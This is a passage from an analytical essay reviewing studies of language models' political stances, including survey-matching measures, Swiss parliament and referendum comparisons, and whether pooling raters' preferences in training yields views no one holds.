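$$A(D_1,D_2)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of answer options and $W$, the Wasserstein distance, is how far one would have to move the answers along the scale to turn one spread into the other. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group says "a great deal". A model that always picks the next option is one step away and scores 0.67. A model that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

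All 60 groups were closer to the US public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The base models, which had no training on human feedback, were closest to moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people, but AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the base models.

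OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, including approval of Joe Biden. Santurkar and colleagues describe this as close to a caricature of liberals. Such lopsided probabilities represent liberals poorly as a group, since liberals disagree with one another, but they are normal for one person, who either approves of the president or doesn't. It would be more unusual for a person to give the most common liberal answer to every question.

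The group whose views a model matched best also changed with the topic. Even text-davinci-003, liberal overall, was closest to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that the models express "a patchwork of disparate opinions", but they add that individuals can also hold seemingly inconsistent beliefs. Dana, the invented voter who wants a maximum income and almost no immigration, would also match different groups on different topics. The models may therefore have a profile that nobody holds, but the patchwork doesn't show that they do.

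### Random answers that resemble a group

Some of these matches may have had nothing to do with opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey, on matters such as sex, income and health insurance. The models tended to favour whichever option was labelled A.

To remove this effect, the researchers asked each question with the options in many different orders and averaged the results. The base models' answers were then spread almost evenly across the options, whatever the question. For example, the models were about as likely to answer yes as no when asked whether a person had given birth in the past year, although most people answer no. The answers of models with further training varied more from question to question, but were still closer to an even spread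 than to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Random answers resemble some groups more than others. If one group splits 50–50 on a question and another splits 90–10, random answers will match the first group exactly and miss the second by 40 points. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the polls Santurkar and colleagues used. The base models seemed to match people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics, whose answers were the most evenly spread among income, ideological and religious groups respectively. The models seemed to represent people over 65 and widowed people badly, and these groups had the least evenly spread answers among age and marital-status groups. The base models' resemblance to moderates is therefore very weak evidence that they shared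 moderates' views.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberals could be an artifact too, though that is less plausible for recent models. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, since updated with models from 2026), Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues shuffled the answer options for 43 models, and nearly all of them still gave largely the same answers. The clear exception was Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest. In a separate test, they had to discard the base version of Mistral Nemo because it answered every question with whichever option came first, "support" or "oppose".

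### "Machine bias"

Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, reject the idea that models take the side of a particular social group. They found that models' answers on each topic are strongly biased and vary little, and that the bias changes randomly from one topic to the next, a pattern they call machine bias. Their 2024 preprint, quoted in *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), sets a stricter standard, under which researchers can call a bias social only if they show that a model consistently favours the position of one person or group. If models never meet that standard, that would support the claim that nobody holds their full set of views.

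Other studies also find low variation. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulated survey samples matched human averages but varied too little. The same model could produce both this result and the nearly even answers that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, although the two look like opposites. A model that always picks option A gives the same answer every time if the order is fixed, but its answers are spread evenly if a researcher shuffles the options. Low variation is therefore evidence of a stance only if the model still gives the same answer after the options are shuffled.

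Even then, low variation is a fault only in a model meant to stand in for a population. Someone with a settled view on abortion would also give the same answer a hundred times in a row. So Boelaert and colleagues have a good reason not to replace survey respondents with a model, but low variation doesn't show that no one holds the model's views.

It is less clear whether the bias is random across topics. A 2024 study by Ceron and colleagues, *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, found that models leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order, according to Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026). Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, say the same study found a preference for particular policies but too little evidence of a consistent worldview. Motoki and colleagues (2025) also found that the size and direction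 of ChatGPT's political lean depended on the theme.

A model can lack a consistent ideology and still resemble many people. For example, being left-wing on welfare and right-wing on crime is a familiar combination. Kiley and colleagues sorted the US public into nine groups, and the largest group's views are close to this. Models also tend to lean liberal on US policy questions. Aldahoul and colleagues compared each model's position on each issue with voters' positions. About half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. If the lean were random, those two figures should have been much closer.

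Both findings may be right for the material each study used. Boelaert and colleagues used the World Values Survey, which also covers religious and cultural values, where party labels probably help less than they do on gun control.

### Sixty-six models and the Swiss parliament

Barmettler's own study compares models with politicians. Smartvote, a Swiss website, matches voters to candidates by their answers to 75 policy questions. Barmettler put the questions to 72 models and kept 66, excluding most of the others because they refused to answer too often. The politicians were 184 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament, who had answered the same questions before the 2023 election. The comparison used 67 of the questions, because eight about budgets didn't suit the method.

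Barmettler then mapped the politicians' views along the two directions in which their answers differed most, which captured 66.8% of the variation. All 66 models fell in one small area of the centre-left. Their average position was nearest to the Green Liberals and Die Mitte ("The Centre"), while individual models ranged from the Social Democrats to Die Mitte. Barmettler detected no difference between Chinese and Western models, or between open and closed ones.

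Comparing the answers question by question gives a different picture. Barmettler scored agreement as

$$100\left(1-\frac{\overline{(a_{\text{model}}-a_{\text{party}})^2}}{100^2}\right)$$

where yes counts as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and no as 0, and the bar means the average over questions and party members. A yes against a no loses all the credit for that question, while a yes against a "rather yes" loses only a sixteenth of it. By this measure, the models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, although many individual models agreed most with the Green Liberals.

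The two-dimensional map leaves out a third of the variation, so a model can be near a party on the map and still disagree with it on many questions. The agreement score favours united parties, because it is harder for any model to agree with a party whose members disagree among themselves. Barmettler repeated the comparison using each party's average answers, and agreement still declined from left-wing to right-wing parties.

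The models also agreed with one another more than politicians in the same party did. Barmettler took one leading model from each of 19 families and found an average agreement of 92.3%, compared with 88.6% within a party. But when Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 24 politically sensitive issues, the models often took opposing stances on several of them.

Agreement between models is not evidence that any person agrees with them. The models' closeness to two real parties is some evidence that at least some people hold similar views. Danish researchers also found that the chatbots they tested were close to existing parties, including the Social Democrats and The Alternative, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). But Barmettler's study, which had answers from 184 politicians, compares the models with the politicians' parties and does not report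 which politician each model was closest to or how many answers they shared.

### Forty-eight referendums

Barmettler found a different pattern after asking nine leading models to vote in 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main version, each model read a short German summary from the official voter booklet and answered yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, so the results cover the other eight models.

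Barmettler compared the models' votes with the parties' official recommendations. On Smartvote, the models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, but in the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. Agreement fell for every party, partly because a yes-or-no format doesn't allow partial agreement, but it fell by 37 points for the Social Democrats and only 6 for the centre-right FDP.

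Two of the eight models rejected most of the 48 proposals. Grok 4.20 supported 3 and Mistral Large supported 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Because left-wing parties more often recommend change, a model that tends to reject change will disagree with them more often even if it isn't right-wing. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 voted yes about half the time.

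Asking about real decisions does not reliably move models' answers to the centre, either. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tested models on three sets of parliamentary votes and found them mostly on the left-progressive side in all three. The Swiss shift may therefore depend on which proposals reached the ballot and how the booklets described them.

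GPT-5.4 chose the same answer as most voters in 47 of the 48 referendums (97.9%), so people clearly do hold each of those 47 stances in the first-choice sense. In the one it missed, the winning side got no more than 55% of the vote. Grok matched the fewest results, at 60.4%.

Taken together, GPT-5.4's votes may still be unusual because they matched the majority almost every time, as in the 30-question example in the previous section. The largest majority in the real data was 84.1%. Even if every referendum had been that one-sided, only about one voter in 400 would have sided with the majority as often as GPT-5.4 did, assuming that people's votes on different proposals were unrelated.

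Real votes are correlated, so the true share is probably higher than this calculation suggests. Someone who usually follows the government's advice, for example, might win very often. In Los Angeles County, Brams and colleagues had the ballots, so they could check how many people had voted for the winning combination. Barmettler had only the totals, so the study doesn't show whether thousands of Swiss centrists share GPT-5.4's profile or nobody does.

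GPT-5.4 may also have reproduced results from its training data, which probably included news reports about most of these referendums. Barmettler calls memorization the most serious problem for this comparison. As a check, Barmettler compared how often models matched the results of referendums held before and after their release. Command A matched 80% of the earlier results and 75% of the later ones, and Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% and 62.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only eight later referendums per model, the check could detect only a very large drop.

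Barmettler also argues that a model relying on memory would answer consistently in every language, and Mistral and Llama did not. But GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four of Switzerland's national languages in 97.9% of the referendums, so this argument does little to rule out recall in the model with the most suspicious score. If GPT-5.4 was recalling the results, its votes reflect past Swiss majorities and may not match how it would answer a user's question about a new proposal.

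### One model, several sets of answers

Some models' answers change with the language of the question, so it isn't clear which set to compare with people's. Mistral Large gave the same answer in all four languages in only half of the referendums. It voted yes 17% of the time in German and 82% of the time in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, although it also refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. Llama 4 Maverick voted yes 94% of the time in Italian and between 54% and 65% of the time in the other languages. A bilingual voter presumably wouldn't change their vote because the booklet was in another language. Almost certainly no Swiss voter shares both Mistral's German answers and its Romansh answers.

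Refusals depended on language and context too. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short German questions but only 13% when Barmettler supplied the full booklet. Grok showed the opposite pattern in French, refusing between 50% and 73% of the questions with longer texts but very few with the short summary. On Smartvote, Barmettler excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, so the centre-left cluster includes only models that answered most of them.

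When one of the remaining models failed to answer a question, Barmettler filled in a score of 50. Smartvote doesn't offer that score, so no politician could have given it. Filling in other values didn't change the finding that the models were to the left of parliament as a whole, but the choice of value would affect a search for exact matches with politicians.

Most of these tests also force the model to choose. Santurkar and colleagues found refusal rates as low as 1–2% in feedback-trained models, even though developers encouraged these models not to take sides on contentious issues. In ordinary conversation, assistants seem to take sides much less. Aldahoul and colleagues gave real users' political prompts to five recent models. Three AI judges, which agreed with one another only moderately, labelled between 64% (Mistral Large 3) and 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of the answers neutral. A profile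 built from forced answers may therefore include many stances that users would rarely see.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, avoided forced choices by asking six models to write essays, speeches and similar texts about 107 Swedish policy proposals, with 77 writing tasks for each proposal. Without instructions to argue for or against, ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the proposals, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support for 50. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. The wording could explain this, since one of the supposedly neutral prompts asked for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

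The Social Democrats were numerically the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Balanced texts also cause a problem similar to that of random survey answers. Bruinsma and colleagues scored the models' texts from −2 (only against) to 2 (only in favour), and took each party's position from voting guides that allow only −2, −1, 1 and 2. A model that always wrote balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, so its closest party would be whichever one chose "completely agree" and "completely disagree" least often, regardless of what that party believed.

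### Models compared with individual voters

Aldahoul and colleagues come closest to comparing a model's full set of views with real people's. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter and answer "support" or "oppose" to 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. Every model was on the Democratic side of a single scale fitted to all the answers.

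To measure how mixed a person's or model's views are, they coded conservative answers as 1 and liberal ones as −1, and calculated the variance. If a share $p$ of the answers is conservative, the average is $2p-1$ and the variance is

$$1-(2p-1)^2=4p(1-p)$$

The variance is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who takes each side equally often. The models averaged 0.60, nearly the same as people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans (0.61). The median voter's variance was 0.79. For a mostly liberal respondent, 0.60 means giving the conservative answer to eight or nine of the 46 questions, and 0.79 means giving it to twelve or thirteen.

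By this measure, the models' views are, if anything, less mixed than those of most Americans. This is evidence against the idea that assistants combine contradictory views from across the political spectrum. But the measure, like a left–right score, doesn't show which questions got conservative answers. Mistral Large, for instance, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. A strong Democrat whose conservative answers were all about abortion could have the same variance.

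The models switched between the two parties' sides much more often when Aldahoul and colleagues had them vote on bills from Congress and cases from the Supreme Court. The typical model had a variance of 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on court cases, where it was often hard to tell from the text which side was liberal. Perhaps the models are consistent mainly when a question makes the political sides obvious.

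Changing the prompt affects individual answers more than the average. When Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instruction or dropped the request to pretend, the new answers agreed with the old ones with a kappa of about 0.7. They take this as a sign that the models' positions are stable, which is probably true of the average position. But if "support" and "oppose" were equally common, a kappa of 0.7 would mean that about 15% of the answers had changed, or roughly seven out of 46. That could easily change which person a search for someone with the same views would find.

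In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four small models 143 questions based on the World Values Survey. He treated each conversation as one respondent, calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, and compared these correlations with those in the human data. This is a version of the third test in the previous section.

A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters did best when Libovický looked at each question separately. With the right settings, its average answers were about as close to Americans' as another Western country's were. But its answers correlated with one another very differently. The distance between its pattern of correlations and the American one was 1.62, whereas the distances between pairs of countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, the distance between the United States and Iran. The model's answers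 were also too strongly correlated overall, so knowing one of them revealed more about the rest than it would for a person.

Other researchers found the same kind of mismatch in models imitating people from named groups. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), simulated respondents' views on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's.

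These correlations support a limited version of the whole-profile claim, that a model can match the public on every question and still produce combinations of answers at the wrong rates. They don't show that the models produce any combination that nobody holds. Views that go together too neatly might even be easier to find among committed partisans. Libovický's models were also small and old by current standards, and an assistant that gives the same answer in every conversation has no correlations to measure.

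A researcher could test the whole-profile claim more directly with existing data by applying the nearest-respondent test from the previous section to the 46 questions that both the models and the voters answered. Testing the acceptance sense would need new data, because the people in these surveys gave their own opinions and never saw a model's.

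## Is the pooling of preferences what causes these views?

Even if a researcher ran those tests and found that nobody shares an assistant's profile, the profile might not come from pooling raters' preferences. A language model learns from the writing of a vast number of people before any rater sees its answers, and that text alone could lead it to favour both generous welfare and tough policing. Developers then usually train the model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and the people who write the examples may be following company guidelines. Preference training typically comes after that, and AI judges may supply some of the preferences.

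Each possible cause predicts a different pattern, which a researcher could check by changing one part of the process and keeping the rest fixed.

| Possible cause | Predicted pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Stances appear before any feedback and follow the text | Same feedback, different starting model |
| Example answers | Stances shift towards those in the examples | Same starting model, different examples |
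| Narrow rater pool | Stances fit the raters but not the public | Same rule, different raters |
| AI feedback | Stances fit the judging model's | Same answers, different judge |
| Pooling rule | Stances fit none of the raters and change with the rule | Same raters' choices, different rule |

In practice the patterns overlap. If the raters lean the same way as the training text, the assistant will probably lean that way too, whichever is responsible. People can also easily mistake the effects of a narrow rater pool for effects of the pooling rule. If all the raters were liberal graduates with identical views, the assistant might represent the public badly, but every rater would share its views. Pooling is the cause only if the raters disagree and the rule combines their preferences into a position that none of them holds.

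Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closer in opinion to liberal, educated people than base models were. This can't settle whether pooling preferences is the cause, because such models have usually been trained on example answers as well as on preferences.

### Stances in the training text

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared three open models with their training data. They chose OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B because the training data for all three is public and doesn't overlap. For each set of pretraining text, they drew a random sample and analysed between 175,000 and 474,000 documents. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

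Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the pretraining text, 6.3 to one in OLMo 3's example answers and 4.5 to one in its preference data. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of those in the later datasets had any political lean. The true ratios may be higher, because when Ceron and colleagues tested the method on news articles that people had already labelled, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

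They then used another model, GPT-5.4 mini, to judge whether documents supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as stronger environmental protection and restrictive migration policy. If $S$ documents support a policy and $O$ oppose it, the data's stance is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

which runs from −1 (all opposed) to 1 (all in favour). To get comparable scores for the models, the researchers asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides. They put each statement in 72 different ways and sampled 30 answers each time.

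The stances of the models and their data had an average correlation of 0.88, though Pythia's correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant. Only OLMo 3 has public data for every training stage, and its stances on all eight policies kept the same direction from the base model to the finished assistant, changing only in strength. If pooled preferences had been the main source of these stances, at least some should have changed direction when preference training began. The model's stance on law and order stayed very weak, even though the preference data had a clearer stance on it than most of the other datasets did.

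This is good evidence against pooling as the source of OLMo 3's general political direction. It is weaker evidence that the pretraining text is the source, because the example answers and preference data lean the same way, so a high correlation with one of them can't show which mattered. Each correlation is also based on only eight policies. A model could keep the same direction on all eight while its answers to particular questions changed, perhaps into a combination that nobody holds.

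A change in strength can matter too, because preference training with a small $\beta$ can turn a modest lean into a near-certain answer.

### What reward models inherit

The training text can also influence the scores meant to represent raters' preferences. A reward model starts out as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the language model it was built from still affects its scores. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the two models scored every possible one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

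Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama tended to favour words about individual achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying language models. It also appeared when they trained their own reward models on identical data, and it was surprisingly durable. One-word answers are very different from a stance on assisted dying, but these models ended up with different values even though the raters' choices were the same. The Borda theorem assumes that training can set each answer's score freely, but these reward models evidently had leanings before that training began.

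Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with demographic groups in the surveys that Santurkar and colleagues used. The models mostly agreed on which groups they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best matches were people from the American South with less formal education, a group that assistants don't usually resemble. This doesn't rule out reward models as a cause of assistants' liberal lean, because Elle turned the scores into probabilities, which are nearly even when the scores for different options are close together. As with the base models' survey answers, nearly even probabilities alone could explain a match with evenly split groups, such as people with low incomes, who also ranked high.

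### Example answers and preference data

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through training to see when their stances changed. At intervals, it asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Most of the change came early, from the example answers. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, a small Llama model's probability of answering neutrally on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on Alpaca instead, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised its probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Each shift matched the slant of the training examples, since 72% of the relevant ones in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's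 creators had set out to teach political values.

Bhatia and colleagues report that preference training on two standard datasets then changed little. This slightly understates the effect, since support on climate change rose by 20 points with one method and 27 with another. But most changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ in tone or length. If raters never get to express a disagreement about immigration, pooling their preferences can't distort it.

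The researchers also tested preference training on answers that do differ in stance. They generated a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts and always marked the same side as preferred. When the supportive answers were preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points. SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't refer back to the starting model, raised it by 15 points, and PPO, a common method for training against a reward model, hardly changed it. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. Preference data can therefore change stances, but the result depends heavily on the algorithm and the starting model.

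The preferences in that test were unanimous, so it had no differing preferences to pool. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, came closer to testing disagreement. They took survey questions that the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently, and mixed the groups' answers in proportions from 0% to 100%. They trained three base models on each mixture, using supervised fine-tuning alone or followed by DPO, by GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers), or by both.

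On questions that the training data covered, every method amplified the imbalance, so the models' answers matched the larger group's views more often than that group's share of the data. This fits the suggestion in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) that standard alignment might make a model's range of answers less like a population's. But the effect was among the strongest with supervised fine-tuning alone, which involves no comparisons between answers, so it can't be unique to preference pooling. It also largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

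Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a lean that a model already had. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on balanced data worked, but DPO on balanced data left the lean mostly unchanged. An assistant could therefore favour one side because of earlier training examples, even if its raters were evenly split.

The study can't show whether the resulting profiles match any real person's views. It represents each group by its majority answer to every question, and there may be no Democrat or Republican who gives all of those answers.

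### Feedback and answers from other models

When an AI judge replaces raters, its priorities may enter the training data. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) estimated how people and models rank 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from the answers they choose when the principles conflict. The distance between two rankings is 0% if they are identical and 100% if one is the reverse of the other.

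Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on human choices, and these models were 14% to 21% away from the human ranking, so raters' priorities seem to have survived pooling. The language models were 39% to 69% away before they were trained with those reward models and 44% to 71% away afterward, so they probably never picked up the raters' priorities. However, the researchers asked the models to judge answers, while the training was meant to change what they write.

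GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, from three different companies, ranked the principles in broadly similar ways. If developers use models like these as judges, their assistants may resemble one another for reasons unrelated to human raters' preferences. Replacing the judge with people, or with a model that ranks the principles differently, would test this.

Stances can also spread through material that has nothing to do with politics. Liu and colleagues trained small models on a larger model's answers to maths problems, general-knowledge questions and language puzzles. The small models sided with a group more when the larger model had learned to side with that group on survey questions than when it had learned the opposite lean. This held whether the researchers grouped the results by training method, set of tasks, demographic attribute or small model. Such spread may help explain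 why the leading models in Barmettler's study agreed with one another more than Swiss politicians in the same party do, although training on similar web text would also explain that.

### Changing the raters

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, changed the raters and kept the starting model fixed. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, usually with quotas, as for citizens' assemblies. From 1,394 PRISM participants, the researchers drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched US adults on seven characteristics, including age, religion and education but not political views. They trained one Llama model on the panel's choices alone (the "hard" version). For the "soft" version, they used everyone's choices but weighted each rater's by that rater's chance $\pi_i$ of being on the panel.

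If $L_i$ is the average training loss on rater $i$'s choices and $k$ is the panel size, the two versions have the same objective on average over possible panels $S$:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}L_i\right]=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i\pi_iL_i$$

The researchers had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. The 8-billion-parameter hard version beat a model trained on all the raters without weighting them 61.8% of the time, while the soft version beat it 52.0% of the time, barely better than chance.

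Because the hard and soft versions have the same average objective, representativeness alone doesn't easily explain why the hard version did so much better. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky one. The hard version was also trained on each of its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the unweighted model was trained on each of its 57,750 about twice. They partly addressed this by retraining the hard version for fewer steps, and it still came first. The soft version's small gain may not be due to representativeness either, since its weights also stopped raters who had made many comparisons from counting for more.

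Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and the experiment used one family of models and an AI judge. More importantly for the question of cause, the researchers measured how well answers followed general principles, not whether any rater shared the resulting model's stances.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared groups of raters. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained seven models on different subsets of these ratings and used GPT-4o mini to score the models' answers.

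Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was 0.046. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. So the choice of raters does affect the model, but modestly. Agreement within each group was also low, so even a model trained on liberals' ratings pooled many conflicting preferences.

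### Changing the rule

Ali and colleagues also compared methods of handling disagreement among the same raters. On average, about three people had rated each answer. The table shows how much each method changed toxicity compared with the untrained models.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
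| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

The gap between averaging and majority voting is 0.071, twice the gap between women's and men's ratings, so the method of combining ratings can matter more than who gave them.

Some of these differences may come from how much data each method had. Raters disagreed about 85% of the answers, so the last method had very little to train on, while the first could use all 5,475 toxicity ratings. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer because each produces at most one label per answer, though majority voting may lose the answers on which no rating has a majority.

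Finer rating scales also helped. A five-point scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for a two-point scale, which discards how strongly raters felt. The choice of algorithm made a bigger difference than the scale. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by only 0.020.

These results show that pooling rules affect what a model learns, but toxicity is a poor stand-in for a contested question because most people want less of it. Producing less toxic text doesn't mean a model has adopted a view that no one holds.

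### The missing experiment

None of these researchers compared a trained model's stances with those of each person whose choices trained it. A decisive experiment would start by asking each rater, say, 30 contested questions, and repeating some of them a few weeks later to separate settled views from noise. The raters would then compare model answers that take different stances on those questions but are similar in length and style.

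The choice of raters affects whether an experiment can show that pooling causes these views. Suppose a third of one panel would answer three questions yes, yes, no, another third yes, no, yes, and the rest no, yes, yes. In a second panel, two thirds would answer yes to everything and one third no to everything. Both panels split two to one in favour of yes on every question, so if the training data doesn't record who gave each answer, it would look the same for both panels and produce the same assistant. If that assistant says yes to everything, it matches most of the second panel and nobody in the first. An experimenter who recruited only the second panel would therefore not see pooling produce a set of views that no rater holds.

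Some questions should also have at least three answers, because Borda and majority voting always agree when there are only two. With four answers to each of 30 questions, a rater could judge every pair in 180 comparisons. Three hundred raters would produce 54,000 comparisons, slightly fewer than Sana and colleagues used.

From one starting model, the researchers would train several versions on the same number of comparisons:

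- one version for each of a sample of individual raters, using only that rater's choices
- a version that pools everyone's choices in the standard way
- a version that uses only the majority's choice on each pair
- a version that uses one randomly drawn rater's choices for each question

Researchers could train one version of the same starting model on each rater's preferences and another on the pooled preferences. They would then count how many stances each version shares with each rater, and how many the raters share with one another. If the single-rater versions match their own raters and the pooled version matches no one, pooling is the likely cause. If the single-rater versions also differ greatly from their raters, the starting model or the training method is probably responsible.

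The researchers should also train a copy of the pooled version with every choice reversed. Stances that come from the raters should reverse, and those that come from earlier training should mostly stay the same. Finally, the raters could say which of the resulting profiles they would accept, including ones they don't hold themselves.

Such an experiment would show what pooling can do to an open model. Outsiders can't rerun the training of a commercial assistant, but its developer could save a copy after each training stage and publish each copy's stances, as Ceron and colleagues did for OLMo 3.

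## When is a compromise that nobody ranks first the right answer?

If such an experiment found that pooling produces stances no rater holds, some of those stances might still be worth keeping. The flatmates who settle on 21 degrees have little reason to object. Whether a compromise is a good answer depends on how much people prefer it to losing outright.

Suppose three equal groups each value their own answer at 10 and the other groups' answers at 0, and everyone values a compromise at $c$. Each group's answer then has an average value of about 3.3. If $c$ is 8, the compromise is easily the best answer on average. If $c$ is 1, the compromise is like the motel between the sea and the mountains, and people would do better on average if any one group got its way. But every group ranks the compromise second in both cases. If raters always pick the answer they value more, they make the same choices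 in both cases, and training favours the compromise each time, as it favoured the even split of visas.

Borda generally rewards broad acceptability, as Halpern and colleagues noted, but the second case shows that it doesn't guarantee it.

A compromise is also easier to justify when people have to share one outcome. A country needs a single law on assisted dying, but an assistant can give different answers to different users. Shirali and colleagues think one policy for everybody is still necessary when the developer can't tell what type of user is asking. They say it may also be preferable when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

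### Can a group hold a view that none of its members hold?

List and Pettit argue that a group can reasonably adopt a conclusion that most of its members reject. A court or a company makes many decisions over time, and other people rely on those decisions being consistent and backed by reasons. Because of the discursive dilemma, consistency sometimes requires such a conclusion, as when the three employees give up their pay rise, but the group can defend it by citing the points that a majority accepts.

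This defence doesn't apply easily to raters. The employees know they belong to a group, choose how it decides and see the result. Raters usually don't meet, and nobody tells them what stance their choices produced. The employees' decision also rests on premises, while a row of training data contains a choice without a reason. If a user asks why the assistant favours an even split of visas, it can write a justification, but no rater can be held responsible for the stance. Shirali and colleagues favour averaging, yet they say the resulting model is a tool for making decisions and not a true representation of users' collective interests.

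The objection applies more to anonymous pooling than to compromise. A negotiator can explain a deal that was nobody's first choice by saying what each side gave up and why the deal was worth it.

### Bland answers and bad packages

Compromises can displace positions that have both passionate supporters and passionate opponents. Members of a parliament usually hear the rival cases before they settle on something in between, but someone who asks an assistant about visas and gets only the proposal to split them evenly may never hear the best argument for putting refugees first. This matters less if the user wants a proposal that everyone in a dispute can accept.

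Most people may also be unable to accept a set of compromises as a whole, even if most can accept each one. If 80% of people can accept each of ten compromises, and accepting one is unrelated to accepting the others, only about 11% can accept all ten.

Compromising on every question can leave everyone worse off than trading one question for another. Suppose one group wants to legalize assisted dying and admit more immigrants, and another wants neither. The first group values getting its way on assisted dying at 10 and on immigration at 2, and the second values them at 2 and 10. If a halfway position is worth half as much, compromising on both questions gives each group 6. Legalizing assisted dying without admitting more immigrants gives each group 10. Neither group holds that combination of views, but both prefer it to the pair of compromises. Training on separate comparisons cannot find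 such trades, because the comparisons don't show which question matters more to each group.

### The case for adding up utilities

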